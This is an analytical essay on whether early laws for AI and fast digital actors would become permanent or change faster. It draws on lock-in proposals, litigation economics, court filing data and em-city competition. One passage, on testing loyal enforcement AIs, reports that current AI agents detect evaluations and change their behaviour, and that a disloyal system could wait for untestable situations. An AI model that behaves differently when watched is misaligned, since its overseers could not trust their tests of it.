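MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions in his Forethought essay. A government would train an AGI to understand its constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then give the AGI the power to do so, perhaps by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to ask the AGI when the text was unclear. Copies in many places would protect the AGI from destruction, and the original version could check whether later ones had changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of the Supreme Court.

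Old constitutions have adapted partly because their interpreters were replaced. Judges appointed in one century can read a phrase differently from those of the century before, so the law changes while the text stays the same. If the original interpreter stayed in charge, neither the law nor the text would change unless the constitution contained an amendment procedure that people could use.

Two countries could bind themselves in the same way by treaty. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems had enforcing the treaty as one of their goals. That would take much better *interpretability*, the ability to work out an AI system's goals from its internal computations. MacAskill thinks both countries might gain, because they could avoid the losses from conflict. Treaties today are easier to leave, since the officials who enforce them answer to a government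 that may change its mind.

An institution would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten stages they would have ruled for 10,230 years.

Their chance of getting that far would depend on the risk at each stage. With a constant 10% chance of losing power in each stage, they would have only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, and would almost certainly lose power in the end. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, their chance of keeping power for ever would be about 81%. Each stage is twice as long as the last, so a constant risk per stage already means that the yearly risk halves each time. The argument therefore needs the yearly risk to fall even faster than that.

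MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects, and that a single country or coalition will dominate the world in the decades after AGI. He expects about a third of the variance in how well the long-run future could go to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But in a forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…?*, he says he is "not very confident". He thinks there is a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. None of these figures is the probability that a particular early law would survive.

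### Enforcement that comes before the court case

A rule can also become hard to change because nobody can break it without being punished. Police and regulators now detect only some offences and punish fewer still. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed could bring about "perfect enforcement", in which they find and penalise even the smallest violation. Civil disobedience would become almost impossible. Reform through the courts could become harder too, because people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before a court heard them.

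The difference in speed would make this worse. If an agent can freeze a digital actor's accounts within a second and a court needs six months to hear the case, an actor with a speed factor of 1,000 would wait 500 subjective years for a hearing. A company in that position would probably obey the rule, even if it expected to win in court. Perfect enforcement would also stop the tactic Curl and colleagues described, in which Uber and Airbnb broke local rules until they were too popular to ban.

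But strict enforcement can also help reformers. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but hardly ever enforced the ban. When a doctor and his patients challenged it, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1961 because they faced no real threat of prosecution. Weak enforcement protected the law from challenge until campaigners opened a birth-control clinic and the police arrested two of them. The Court struck the law down in 1965. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict execution was the best way to get bad laws repealed.

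Whether a bad law lasts therefore depends heavily on how the system enforces it. If the system imposes a fine that a court can later cancel, perfect enforcement would give almost everyone a reason and the legal standing to challenge the law. If it makes the forbidden act impossible, or takes the money needed for a lawsuit, the law may never reach a court. To prevent this, legislators could require the enforcing agents to suspend a penalty until a court had ruled. Kolt also warns that perfect enforcement would give great power to those who control the agents, and they would have little reason to agree to such a requirement.

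### Whether one power would have to dominate

Hanson replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He objected that immortality alone neither keeps values stable nor lets anyone take over the world. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "consistently rots" as programmers alter it and its surroundings change. He argued that values would freeze only if one power kept its own values stable and defeated everyone else. He thought this might be possible only if a single AI system got far ahead of all others, which he doubted would happen.

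His point about competition has some historical support. Japan once suppressed guns almost completely, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. *AGI and Lock-in* itself uses this example to show how outsiders can upset a stable arrangement.

MacAskill's later essay describes ways early rules could last without a single dominant power. Individual countries could freeze their own constitutions, or treaties could bind rivals together. A balance of power might also last if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought concedes that defenders' past advantages were temporary, since attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. According to the essay, defence would stay ahead mainly once people have settled other star systems, which is a weak basis for predictions about early laws on Earth.

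An ordinary law needs less protection than a whole system of values, because a government already has far more force than anyone else within its borders. Whether the law lasts then depends on how much it puts the country at a disadvantage against others. A requirement to register every copy of a digital actor might be almost no disadvantage and last indefinitely. A limit on the number of copies could greatly reduce a country's growth, and its government would have a strong reason to drop the limit if a neighbour had none, unless both had signed the kind of treaty that MacAskill describes.

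### Whether a system could learn and keep its goals

Backups protect a system's data from accidental changes, but they don't protect its goals from changes caused by learning, which can happen even when the hardware is working perfectly. If designers could store a system's goals in a separate file that learning never touched, protecting that file would be enough, as Finnveden confirmed in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. In humans, however, values seem to be spread across many habits and patterns of thought. If AGI is similar, new experience might alter its goals, which is the reason for the elaborate system of resets and supervisors.

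The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the same discussion. In his example, a civilisation has fixed pleasure as its goal, and one of its AI systems discovers an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all accept it and end up pursuing something other than pleasure. Majority votes and original copies would not help, because each copy would make the same mistake.

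Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought a civilisation that wanted to keep reasoning about its values could reduce the risk by repeating its reasoning under many different conditions, and that a competent one would probably get things right. A civilisation that wanted no change at all could forbid all its systems from doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he said this "seems like a bad idea".

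Dai doubted that anyone could build a reliable filter for such arguments, since new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. Riedel stressed that the paper was mostly about technological feasibility and did not argue that lock-in was desirable or likely. Dai questioned that focus, replying that if the only way to fix a goal forever destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than its feasibility.

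An AI judge could keep a rule's interpretation constant by refusing to consider new arguments, but it would then handle new kinds of dispute badly. If it did consider new arguments, it might slowly change the rule. A country would have to accept either worse decisions or less permanence, much as a court does when it chooses how closely to follow precedent.

People may also be unable to give an AI system the intended goal, which researchers call the *alignment problem*. The philosopher Michael Plant pointed out that the paper seems to conflict with the common warning that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that even pessimists think people could solve alignment with enough time and unlimited attempts. His reply supports the claim that permanent institutions are possible at some point. It gives less support to the idea that the first laws for digital actors would become permanent, because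 governments would write those laws when alignment was least advanced.

Testing is a particular weakness. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on realistic simulations to check that a system is still loyal, and argues that testers as capable as the system could spot any clue that would reveal the test. Kolt reports that current AI agents often detect evaluations and change their behaviour in response. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that some situations cannot be simulated, and that a disloyal system could wait for one of them. It proposes extra supervision in those situations and tools for inspecting the system's reasoning, but admits considerable uncertainty about how good those tools will be.

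### Who would want a permanent rule

Dictators are the most obvious people to want permanent rules, but *AGI and Lock-in* lists others. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom, and nearly everyone might support a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. If AGI made people extremely rich, they could secure a great deal of stability without giving up much else.

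Humans would have another motive to make institutions last if digital actors sped up politics and war. At 1,000 times the present pace, a person could see as much upheaval in one year as people have seen in the past thousand. Leaders who only wanted to survive and stay in office might therefore make their institutions much more stable than today's. Once they had paid for surveillance and loyal enforcement systems, keeping them running longer could cost little.

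Not all of these motives are reasons to freeze the content of the law. A group that wanted to protect democracy could make the voting system permanent and leave everything else open to change. The paper describes this kind of stability as plausibly good. Most early statutes would then be as easy to repeal as before, or perhaps easier, because no faction could block a lawful vote by force.

Rules could also become fixed without anyone intending it. Kolt notes that agents that draft laws and agents that decide cases may run on the same few models, so a single model's legal assumptions could spread through the whole system. With no competing interpretations, an early reading of a statute might go unchallenged. But AI companies now replace their leading models within months, and each replacement could bring a new reading. Shared models would preserve early law only if governments kept using the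 same model, as MacAskill's scheme requires.

MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. The view that early rules would become permanent depends on this historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. The baseball exemption fit the pattern for 76 years but not afterward.

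### The DAO theft

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a shared digital ledger, had to decide whether to let a self-executing rule stand. Ethereum runs on thousands of computers that all keep the same record, and anyone can add a program that the network will run automatically. That spring, programmers used it to launch The DAO, an investment fund without managers. Investors contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, and were to vote on how to spend it. Under the fund's terms, its code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

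On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code. The program paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance, so the attacker could request the same money repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million, into an account they controlled. The writer of an anonymous letter, who may not have been the attacker, claimed that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code allowed them. A delay built into the program prevented anyone from spending the money for several weeks.

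Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the ledger's software, which moved the money to an account where investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by ether held, about 87% of the vote supported the change, although the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to the new version. At a speed factor of 1,000, the attacker would have had 90 subjective years in those 33 days to look for a way around the delay.

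A minority refused to switch because they believed that nobody should rewrite the ledger for any reason. They continued the old record as Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the money. The original rule therefore survived, but only for those who stayed with it.

The case shows that automatic execution does not make a rule permanent when people can replace the software that executes it. It does not test the schemes of MacAskill or of Finnveden and his co-authors, in which loyal AI systems would prevent that replacement. Ethereum's users also did not change its rules for everyone who lost money. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the network had a stake in reversing the theft. In 2017 another flaw froze about 500,000 ether in digital wallets made by the company Parity. This affected far fewer people, and the community rejected a proposal to release the money.

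## The view that legal change would speed up

Judges can revise a rule only when somebody brings a case about it, and people seldom do, because lawsuits are expensive and most disputes are settled privately. Baseball's antitrust exemption, for example, came before the Supreme Court only three times in its first fifty years. If AI made lawsuits cheap, judges would have many more chances to revise early rules. Legislatures that drafted with AI could also replace statutes more often, and places with better laws might grow faster than the rest.

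### Cheaper contracts and cheaper lawsuits

In *AI and the law* (2024), the economist Henry Thompson gives the most detailed version of the argument about lawsuits. Thompson treats generative AI as a tool that lets lawyers do more work in an hour, so that each task costs their clients less. Lawyers write contracts before a dispute and argue in court after one. Cheaper contracts would tend to reduce the number of court cases, while cheaper litigation would tend to increase it.

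In Thompson's example, Quincy wants to buy a used van from Genevieve. They could pay a lawyer to write down who will pay if the battery dies or the tyres wear out, or they could leave gaps in the contract for a court to fill later. Each extra clause costs more to write than the last and deals with a less important problem, so they stop when the next clause would cost more than it saves. AI makes clauses cheaper, so the contract covers more and leaves less to argue about. Thompson calls this the *contracting effect*. But AI also makes a court case cheaper, so Quincy has less reason to pay for a thorough contract and may be more willing to go to trial. Both changes are part of the *litigation effect*.

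Which effect is larger depends on the business. In commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where almost any delay is expensive, Thompson expects firms to write fuller contracts and go to court less. He expects the reverse for commodities and mass-produced consumer goods. Those predictions assume AI reduces both kinds of cost by a similar amount, which nobody has shown.

*Tort law* covers civil wrongs such as negligence, assault and defamation, whose victims usually have no contract with whoever harmed them. Only the litigation effect applies to these claims, so Thompson expects tort law to change faster, but he is uncertain about contract and property law. Torts made up 2% of the cases that people brought to American state courts in 2019, compared with 17% for contracts. His firmest prediction therefore covers a small part of what courts do, though that part would include cases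 where a digital actor injured a stranger.

### When a dispute goes to trial

Suppose the van explodes and Quincy sues Genevieve. He puts his chance of winning at *p*, and she puts it at *q*. The court would award him *J* if he won, and a trial would cost him *Cp* and her *Cd*. He expects to gain *pJ* − *Cp* from a trial, so he won't settle for less. She expects to lose *qJ* + *Cd*, so she won't pay more. They can settle only if his minimum is no higher than her maximum, which means that

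(*p* − *q*)*J* ≤ *Cp* + *Cd*.

The left side is how much they disagree about what the case is worth. The right side is what they would save together by avoiding a trial. The table uses an award of $100,000, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, so they disagree by $20,000.

| Each side's trial costs | Least Quincy will accept | Most Genevieve will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 | They can settle |
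| $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | They can settle only at $50,000 |
| $7,500 | $52,500 | $47,500 | Trial |

It is uncertain how far costs will fall. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) cites one study in which AI made people 12% to 32% faster at legal tasks, and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. If costs fell in proportion, a 32% gain would reduce the $15,000 cost to about $11,400, and Quincy and Genevieve could still settle. A 130% gain would reduce it to about $6,500, and they would go to trial.

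The calculation assumes the American practice, in which each side pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, where the loser pays for both, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)(*J* + *Cp* + *Cd*) ≤ *Cp* + *Cd*. With the same estimates and award, settlement fails once total costs drop below $25,000 instead of $20,000, so cheaper litigation produces more trials under both rules.

But the case goes to trial only if Quincy is more optimistic about his case than Genevieve is. If *p* is no higher than *q*, they can settle even when lawsuits cost nothing. An AI system that predicted verdicts well might bring their estimates closer together. At 0.55 and 0.45, the disagreement would be worth $10,000, which is less than their combined costs of $15,000 ($7,500 each), so they could settle. Thompson mentions prediction in a footnote but leaves it out of his model. Hanson expects archived copies of an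 em to help show what it knew and intended at the time, which would also reduce disagreement. A society of ems might therefore hold few trials even if lawsuits were very cheap.

### Whether more litigation improves the law

Thompson also predicts that tort law will become more efficient as it changes faster. He relies on a theory that the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest published separately in 1977. Under it, a liability rule is efficient if it holds responsible whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a factory could prevent a leak for $1,000 a year, while its neighbours would have to spend $5,000 a year to protect themselves. Neighbours left to bear the loss would save $5,000 a year by overturning the rule, whereas a factory made to pay would save only $1,000. People are therefore likely to challenge the inefficient rule more often.

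Priest held that this would work even if judges decided cases at random, because efficient rules would come up for review less often and so last longer. In an invented example with 100 rules, people challenge a fifth of the inefficient rules and a tenth of the efficient ones each year, and judges reverse half of those challenged. In the long run, about 67 of the rules will be efficient, and judges will reverse about seven rules a year. If AI doubles both rates of challenge, about 67 rules will still be efficient, but judges will reverse about 13 a year. Faster litigation brings the law to this long-run mix sooner, but after that judges reverse as many efficient rules as inefficient ones each year.

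The initial rules would also lose their effect sooner. Half of their effect on the mix would be gone after about two years, compared with about four before AI. That would be the opposite of path dependence, but it would happen only if judges gave no weight to precedent.

In *Judge Made Law*, a survey of later research, Rubin (1998) concluded that models like his had failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient. One problem is that a challenge can strengthen a precedent, as George Toolson's did for baseball in 1953. Another, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out, is that litigation favours whichever side can most easily organise and pay for it. Rubin also cites his work with Martin Bailey, which found that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern tort law. If so, tort law is unlikely to show the steady improvement that Thompson predicts. AI would make lawsuits cheaper for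 scattered victims, but a company with thousands of agents could still coordinate a long campaign of cases much more easily.

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether judges had moved towards an efficient rule. They collected 461 decisions by American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 on the *economic loss rule* in construction disputes. Under this rule, a person who has lost only money cannot sue in tort. If a builder fits windows so badly that they let in rain, the owner can't use tort law to recover the cost of refitting them, but can use it to recover the cost of furniture the water ruins. Niblett and colleagues thought the rule was probably efficient in construction, because owners and builders can agree beforehand who will bear such losses.

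If the law was becoming more efficient, courts should have made fewer exceptions over time. They did for about twenty years, but then exceptions became more common again. Exceptions that most other states rejected fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s and then rose. Colorado's courts let property owners sue builders in tort, while a court in neighbouring Utah refused to allow this in a very similar case. Niblett and colleagues say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written ten years earlier.

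Construction technology changed little during those years, so it does not explain the reversal. But the economic loss rule concerns the disputed boundary between contract and tort, and courts may settle less controversial rules more easily. Facts missing from the data might also justify some of the exceptions. But judges seem to have found the unusual exceptions hard to defend, since at least one judge dissented in 19% of the cases that applied them, compared with 9% of the cases that applied widely accepted exceptions.

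The study is stronger evidence against steady improvement than against faster change. It also bears on another of Thompson's predictions, that if tort law changed faster than contract law, people would try to bring contract disputes as tort claims. The economic loss rule largely prevents this. If more people tried it, judges would have to decide more often how firmly to apply the rule, and the decisions from 1970 to 2005 suggest they would not all agree.

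More trials would not necessarily produce more new law, because appeal courts make the rulings that bind other courts, and they hear only a tiny minority of disputes. Legal change would speed up only if enough of the extra trials led to appeals and the appeal judges had time to hear them. Thompson's model does not cover appeals. Zywicki criticises Rubin and Priest for a similar omission, since they explain people's demand for new rulings but not how courts supply them.

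### Filings since people began using AI

People without lawyers were among the first to use AI to sue more cheaply. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which people represented themselves had long been about 11% but reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same rise. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers filed 27,370 suits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025, a 52% increase. The 2026 count had already reached 29,323 by May.

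AI's share of the increase is less certain. More than 18% of self-represented complaints showed signs of AI-generated text by 2026, up from almost none in 2019, according to *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a client notice from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The same share in 2025 would be about 7,500 suits, roughly half of the increase since 2023. Some people may also ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves, and a text detector would miss those cases.

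In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says the research has not proved that AI caused people to sue. He notes that consumer debt and defaults have also grown, and that self-represented filings rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent rise was much larger and took much less time, so debt would need to have had a far stronger effect this time to explain all of it.

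The growth is greatest in fairly simple cases, such as consumer credit disputes, foreclosures, civil rights claims and employment discrimination. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, as saying that self-represented employment suits had risen 49% in a year. eDiscovery Today reports that the growth is less obvious in complex cases such as patent and product liability suits. Product liability is a major branch of tort law, so these early figures do not fit Thompson's prediction very well. However, they cover only federal courts, and Americans bring most tort cases in state courts.

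Judges are worried about the workload. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal district judge in Minnesota, called the surge an "existential threat". Shah and Levy found that the new cases also contain more motions for judges to rule on, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, which notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But backlogs may not have grown yet. AI Directory's *AI tools driving more self represented court cases US*, a second-hand summary of the research, reports no evidence that cases were taking longer and no increase in dismissals.

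Thompson warns that courts might also respond by raising filing fees or tightening the rules on *standing*, which determine who has enough at stake to sue. The resulting drop in cases could prevent the faster evolution of law that he predicts. In the van example with costs of $7,500 each, a $5,000 trial fee would raise total costs to $20,000 and make a settlement just possible again. A fee that size would also keep a poor tenant out of court but hardly affect a large company, so rules that mainly hurt poor people would face fewer challenges.

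### AI in lawmaking and judging

ChatGPT wrote a law about water meters that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed in 2023. It is the only AI-drafted law already in force that Kolt mentions. According to Kolt, the United Arab Emirates has said it will use AI to draft national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly intends to write regulations with it.

Writing the first draft of a rule faster does little to shorten the public comment period or a court challenge. But an agency that needed fewer staff for each rule could work on more rules at once. If each rule still took four years and the agency worked on twice as many at a time, it would issue twice as many rules a year but still take four years to respond to a new problem. The law could therefore change more often and still respond late to each new technology.

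Some US federal judges use AI to research case law and draft opinions. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge, asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means while considering whether an insurance policy covered work on a trampoline. He described the experiment in a separate opinion that set no precedent. In October 2025 two other federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare orders, since withdrawn, that contained serious errors. In all these cases a human judge was still responsible for the decision.

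If AI systems decided cases, they might change the law less than human judges do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. The study tested only one simulated case, on a model that newer ones have far surpassed. But if governments chose AI judges for their consistency, early precedents could last longer even as cases multiplied. Thompson's argument depends on courts being willing to overturn old rules, as well as having time to hear challenges.

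### Law that changes too fast to know

Kolt warns that AI agents could write rules faster than anyone else could learn them. In the earlier example, there are 3,600 significant changes to commercial law a year. A fast em could find that almost static, but a human shopkeeper would face about ten changes every day.

Kolt draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued that rules must be public, understandable, reasonably stable and possible to obey. AI-made law could fail in any of these respects. For example, agents might write opinions that no person could understand, or require precautions against more risks than a person could monitor. Kolt also discusses rules that adjust themselves in real time, which some online communities of AI agents already have. If a rule is neither general nor public, he thinks it stops being law and becomes arbitrary power.

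Software could tell people what the law was at any moment. The computer scientist Michael Genesereth imagined a computerised policeman in the back seat of a car who tells the driver the speed limit and where parking is legal. Such software would help people obey today's rules, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to sign a 20-year lease. Thompson expects investors to hold back if the rules governing their returns change too quickly. He also thinks that people who want stability may write contracts that keep their disputes out of court. If enough of them did so, courts would hear fewer cases and case law would change more slowly again.

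Genesereth's policeman appears in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston 2023), which proposes law as the main way to keep AI systems safe. Johnston argues that legal procedure should restrain change once law can change "at AI speeds". Lawmakers would analyse and simulate a new law before adopting it, and correct any mistakes quickly afterwards. He also suggests compulsory cooling-off periods for some transactions, so that humans could keep up with faster AI systems. He wants legal systems to be more nimble as well as more careful.

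The essay doesn't define "too fast", and the definition depends on whose experience of time lawmakers use. A one-day cooling-off period would barely inconvenience most people, but an actor with a speed factor of 1,000 would experience it as a wait of nearly three years. Fast actors would have a strong reason to move to a place without such a delay.

### Competition between em cities

Hanson argues that competition improves social institutions as well as machines. In his em economy, places that kept bad laws would lose out, and unproductive practices would disappear faster than they do in our world. Most ems would live in a few large city-states. A city might choose policies with *decision markets*, in which people bet on the results of each option and the government picks the one with the best forecast. It might also replace central planning of land use with auctions, or let people bet on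 how court cases will end.

Fast growth would make this selection quicker in calendar time. Suppose two em cities start out the same size, and one has laws that let it double 11 times for every 10 times the other does. By the time the slower city had doubled 20 times, the faster one would be four times as large. At one doubling a month, that would take 20 months. At the present rate of one every 15 years, it would take 300 years, during which a war or a lucky discovery might matter much more than either city's laws.

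The argument depends on real competition, which Hanson's scenario mostly assumes. An early law that let only existing companies make copies could prevent that competition. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the economy he describes, although he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. His scenario therefore can't show that competition would remove early laws that restrict it.

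Ems would also have to be able to leave a badly governed city. Moving a software mind is easy, but ems running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. An em that left would lose easy contact with its colleagues and customers unless they left too, and it would have only a few large cities to choose from. A city with mediocre laws could therefore keep most of its residents for a long time.

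Even a city under competitive pressure may be unable to change its laws. Hanson thinks that shifting coalitions of *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one human, might dominate city politics and make lobbying very expensive. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than today, partly because leaders could run faster than their subjects. Such a ruler could improve the law quickly, or keep a profitable monopoly until the city fell so far behind that its residents abandoned it.

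"Efficient" in this argument means good for growth, not necessarily fair. Hanson's list of possible new institutions includes selling votes and citizenship. If an early law protecting low-paid ems raised a city's costs, competition might quickly remove it, unless every rival city had the same law.

Competition can also preserve an early rule that most cities share. A city might write a better contract law than its neighbours, but its firms would still need to trade with theirs. If the neighbours' firms preferred to sign agreements under the law they already knew, the city could do better by keeping the old rule, just as railway builders matched the gauge of the lines they were joining.

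## Whether early rules should be general, detailed or temporary

An early law that every em city shares could survive competition between those cities, so its effects would depend heavily on how legislators wrote it. They could state broad principles and leave judges to apply them, specify exactly what a fast digital actor may do, or give the law an expiry date.

### The case for general principles

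*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators should usually not write new laws for a new technology. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks people react to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation. His examples include the printing press, comic books and the passenger lift.

Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake for lifts in New York in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope that held up his platform. A department store installed a passenger lift three years later, but customers refused to use it and the store took it out. Courts handled lift accidents under the ordinary law of negligence, asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet a minute (just over two miles an hour). Minnesota required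 licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson thinks such laws go wrong partly because legislators cannot know enough. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals, who often discover it only when they have to make a choice. Legislators therefore ask the industry for help, and the largest companies can offer the most. In 2018, California hurriedly passed a privacy law to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists. In its assessment of the law, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Once a law like this is in force, it is hard to repeal, even after the technology has changed.

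He also thinks existing law covers most harms. When ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, nobody needed a new law on defamation by machine, because a company can be liable for carelessly publishing a damaging falsehood whether or not a human wrote it. A website with a fake countdown timer breaks a 1914 federal statute against "unfair or deceptive" practices. His preferred law therefore includes broad old statutes as well as common law.

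Dickinson builds on the work of Richard Epstein, who argued in 1980 that law serves people best by staying constant. Epstein reasoned that fraud is the same wrong whatever tool the fraudster uses, and that people can change how they live "within a persistent set of legal rules". He later wrote that modern business could manage with the Roman law of contract, updated a little. So for Epstein, the persistence of early rules is mostly good. A fast digital actor could benefit from it even more than a person. If a contract rule stayed the same for ten calendar years, an actor with a speed factor of 1,000 could rely on it for 10,000 subjective years of planning.

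Dickinson's history is less persuasive than his legal analysis. Early lifts killed people, as he acknowledges, and he doesn't compare accident rates in states with and without lift laws. He also wants legal responses to come after harm occurs. That works well if the first few accidents are small and a court can decide a case before many more happen. A company that could copy a faulty agent a million times overnight might cause most of the damage before anyone filed a lawsuit.

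### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, when few people used computers. The Act made it a crime to access certain government computers without authorisation, or to "exceed authorized access" to them. By 1996 Congress had extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and allowed victims to sue. The wording about access stayed the same as computers became common in offices and people began carrying smartphones.

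Employers often tell staff to use work computers only for work. If breaking that policy counted as exceeding authorised access, an employee who checked personal email would be committing a federal crime. Dickinson describes how companies brought claims under the Act in ordinary business disputes, while prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge. Appeals courts disagreed for years about whether breaking such a policy violated the Act.

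The Supreme Court decided the question in 2021, in the case of a police officer named Van Buren. He had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was entitled to use for his job. The Court ruled for him by six to three. It held that people exceed their access when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they look up information they are allowed to see for a bad reason.

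The problem took 35 years to correct, which supports Dickinson's warning that early laws outlive the conditions they were written for. But the case is weaker evidence for general wording, because "exceeds authorized access" is already broad and names no particular technique, much like the principles he prefers. A more detailed statute might have done less harm. The legal scholars Patricia Bellia and Orin Kerr wanted courts to apply the Act only to people who had bypassed a technical barrier, such as a password. Broad wording is also more dangerous in a criminal statute, because a prosecutor can use it to pick a target.

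### Rules against standards

Lawyers distinguish a *rule* in the narrow sense, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, from a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Most drivers prefer a numerical limit. Montana used a reasonableness standard for speeding from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court found the standard too vague to enforce.

The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write, because legislators must settle their content in advance, while standards cost more to apply. A rule is therefore a better choice than a standard if people will apply it often before it goes out of date.

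Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $1 each time somebody applies it, while a general standard costs $1 million to write and $100 each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 91,000 uses. If companies face the question 1,000 times a year, that takes 91 years, by which time the rule may be useless. If a million agents each face it once a day, it takes just over two hours. Fast digital actors therefore make precise rules more valuable, though the rules also go out of date sooner. If AI legal advice cut the cost of applying the standard to $2, the rule would still become cheaper after only nine days.

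### Assumptions in neutral wording

Legislators who use *technology-neutral drafting* try to make a statute last by describing what people do without naming the machines they use. For example, the US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any physical medium "now known or later developed". But in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) say that even this wording may contain assumptions about the technology of its time. They also say that courts have struggled to apply it to works people make with AI. Home video recorders and streaming had already caused disputes that Congress did not foresee.

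An old common-law principle can also contain an assumption. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, gives the example of the doctrine that landowners own the air above their land "up to the heavens". The doctrine did no harm while the air was useless for transport, but after the aeroplane was invented it would have made every flight a series of trespasses, and American judges abandoned it. The example counts against Epstein's preference for constancy but supports Dickinson's confidence in the courts.

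Technology-neutral wording could still fail for digital actors. A statute that guarantees every worker eight hours' rest a day mentions no technology, but it is suited to workers who live at human speed. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those eight hours as about 11 months.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that no drafting technique can prevent all the legal problems new technologies cause without weakening at least some laws. A new technology may need a special law, as railways did. It may also leave people unsure how existing law applies, make that law cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for it. She thinks drafters are therefore trying to solve the wrong problem, and that the legal system as a whole should treat technologies fairly as they change. This requires courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep updating the law.

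If she is right, the wording of an early statute matters less than how quickly courts and agencies can revise it, so careful drafting can't make up for slow institutions. Courts and agencies may also lack the authority to revise statutes. In 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed letting judges revise outdated statutes the way they revise precedents. American courts never fully adopted the idea, because critics thought it gave judges too much power.

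### When a rule counts as obsolete

Salvador reviewed 62 works published between 1930 and 2024 that call laws obsolete, and found that few define the word. He proposes that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions, making it less likely to have mainly desirable effects. This can happen in four ways. The table gives his examples and an invented law requiring an employee to approve every new copy of an AI agent.

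| What goes wrong | Salvador's example | The invented law |
|---|---|---|
| People stop obeying the rule | The internet made it cheap to infringe copyright | Companies make copies faster than inspectors can count them |
| People obey it, but it no longer achieves its aim | A wiretapping law protected messages in transit but not stored email | Employees approve thousands of copies an hour without checking them |
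| Its purpose disappears | An 1872 Californian law presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child, and DNA tests can now settle the question | Software checks each copy better than an employee can |
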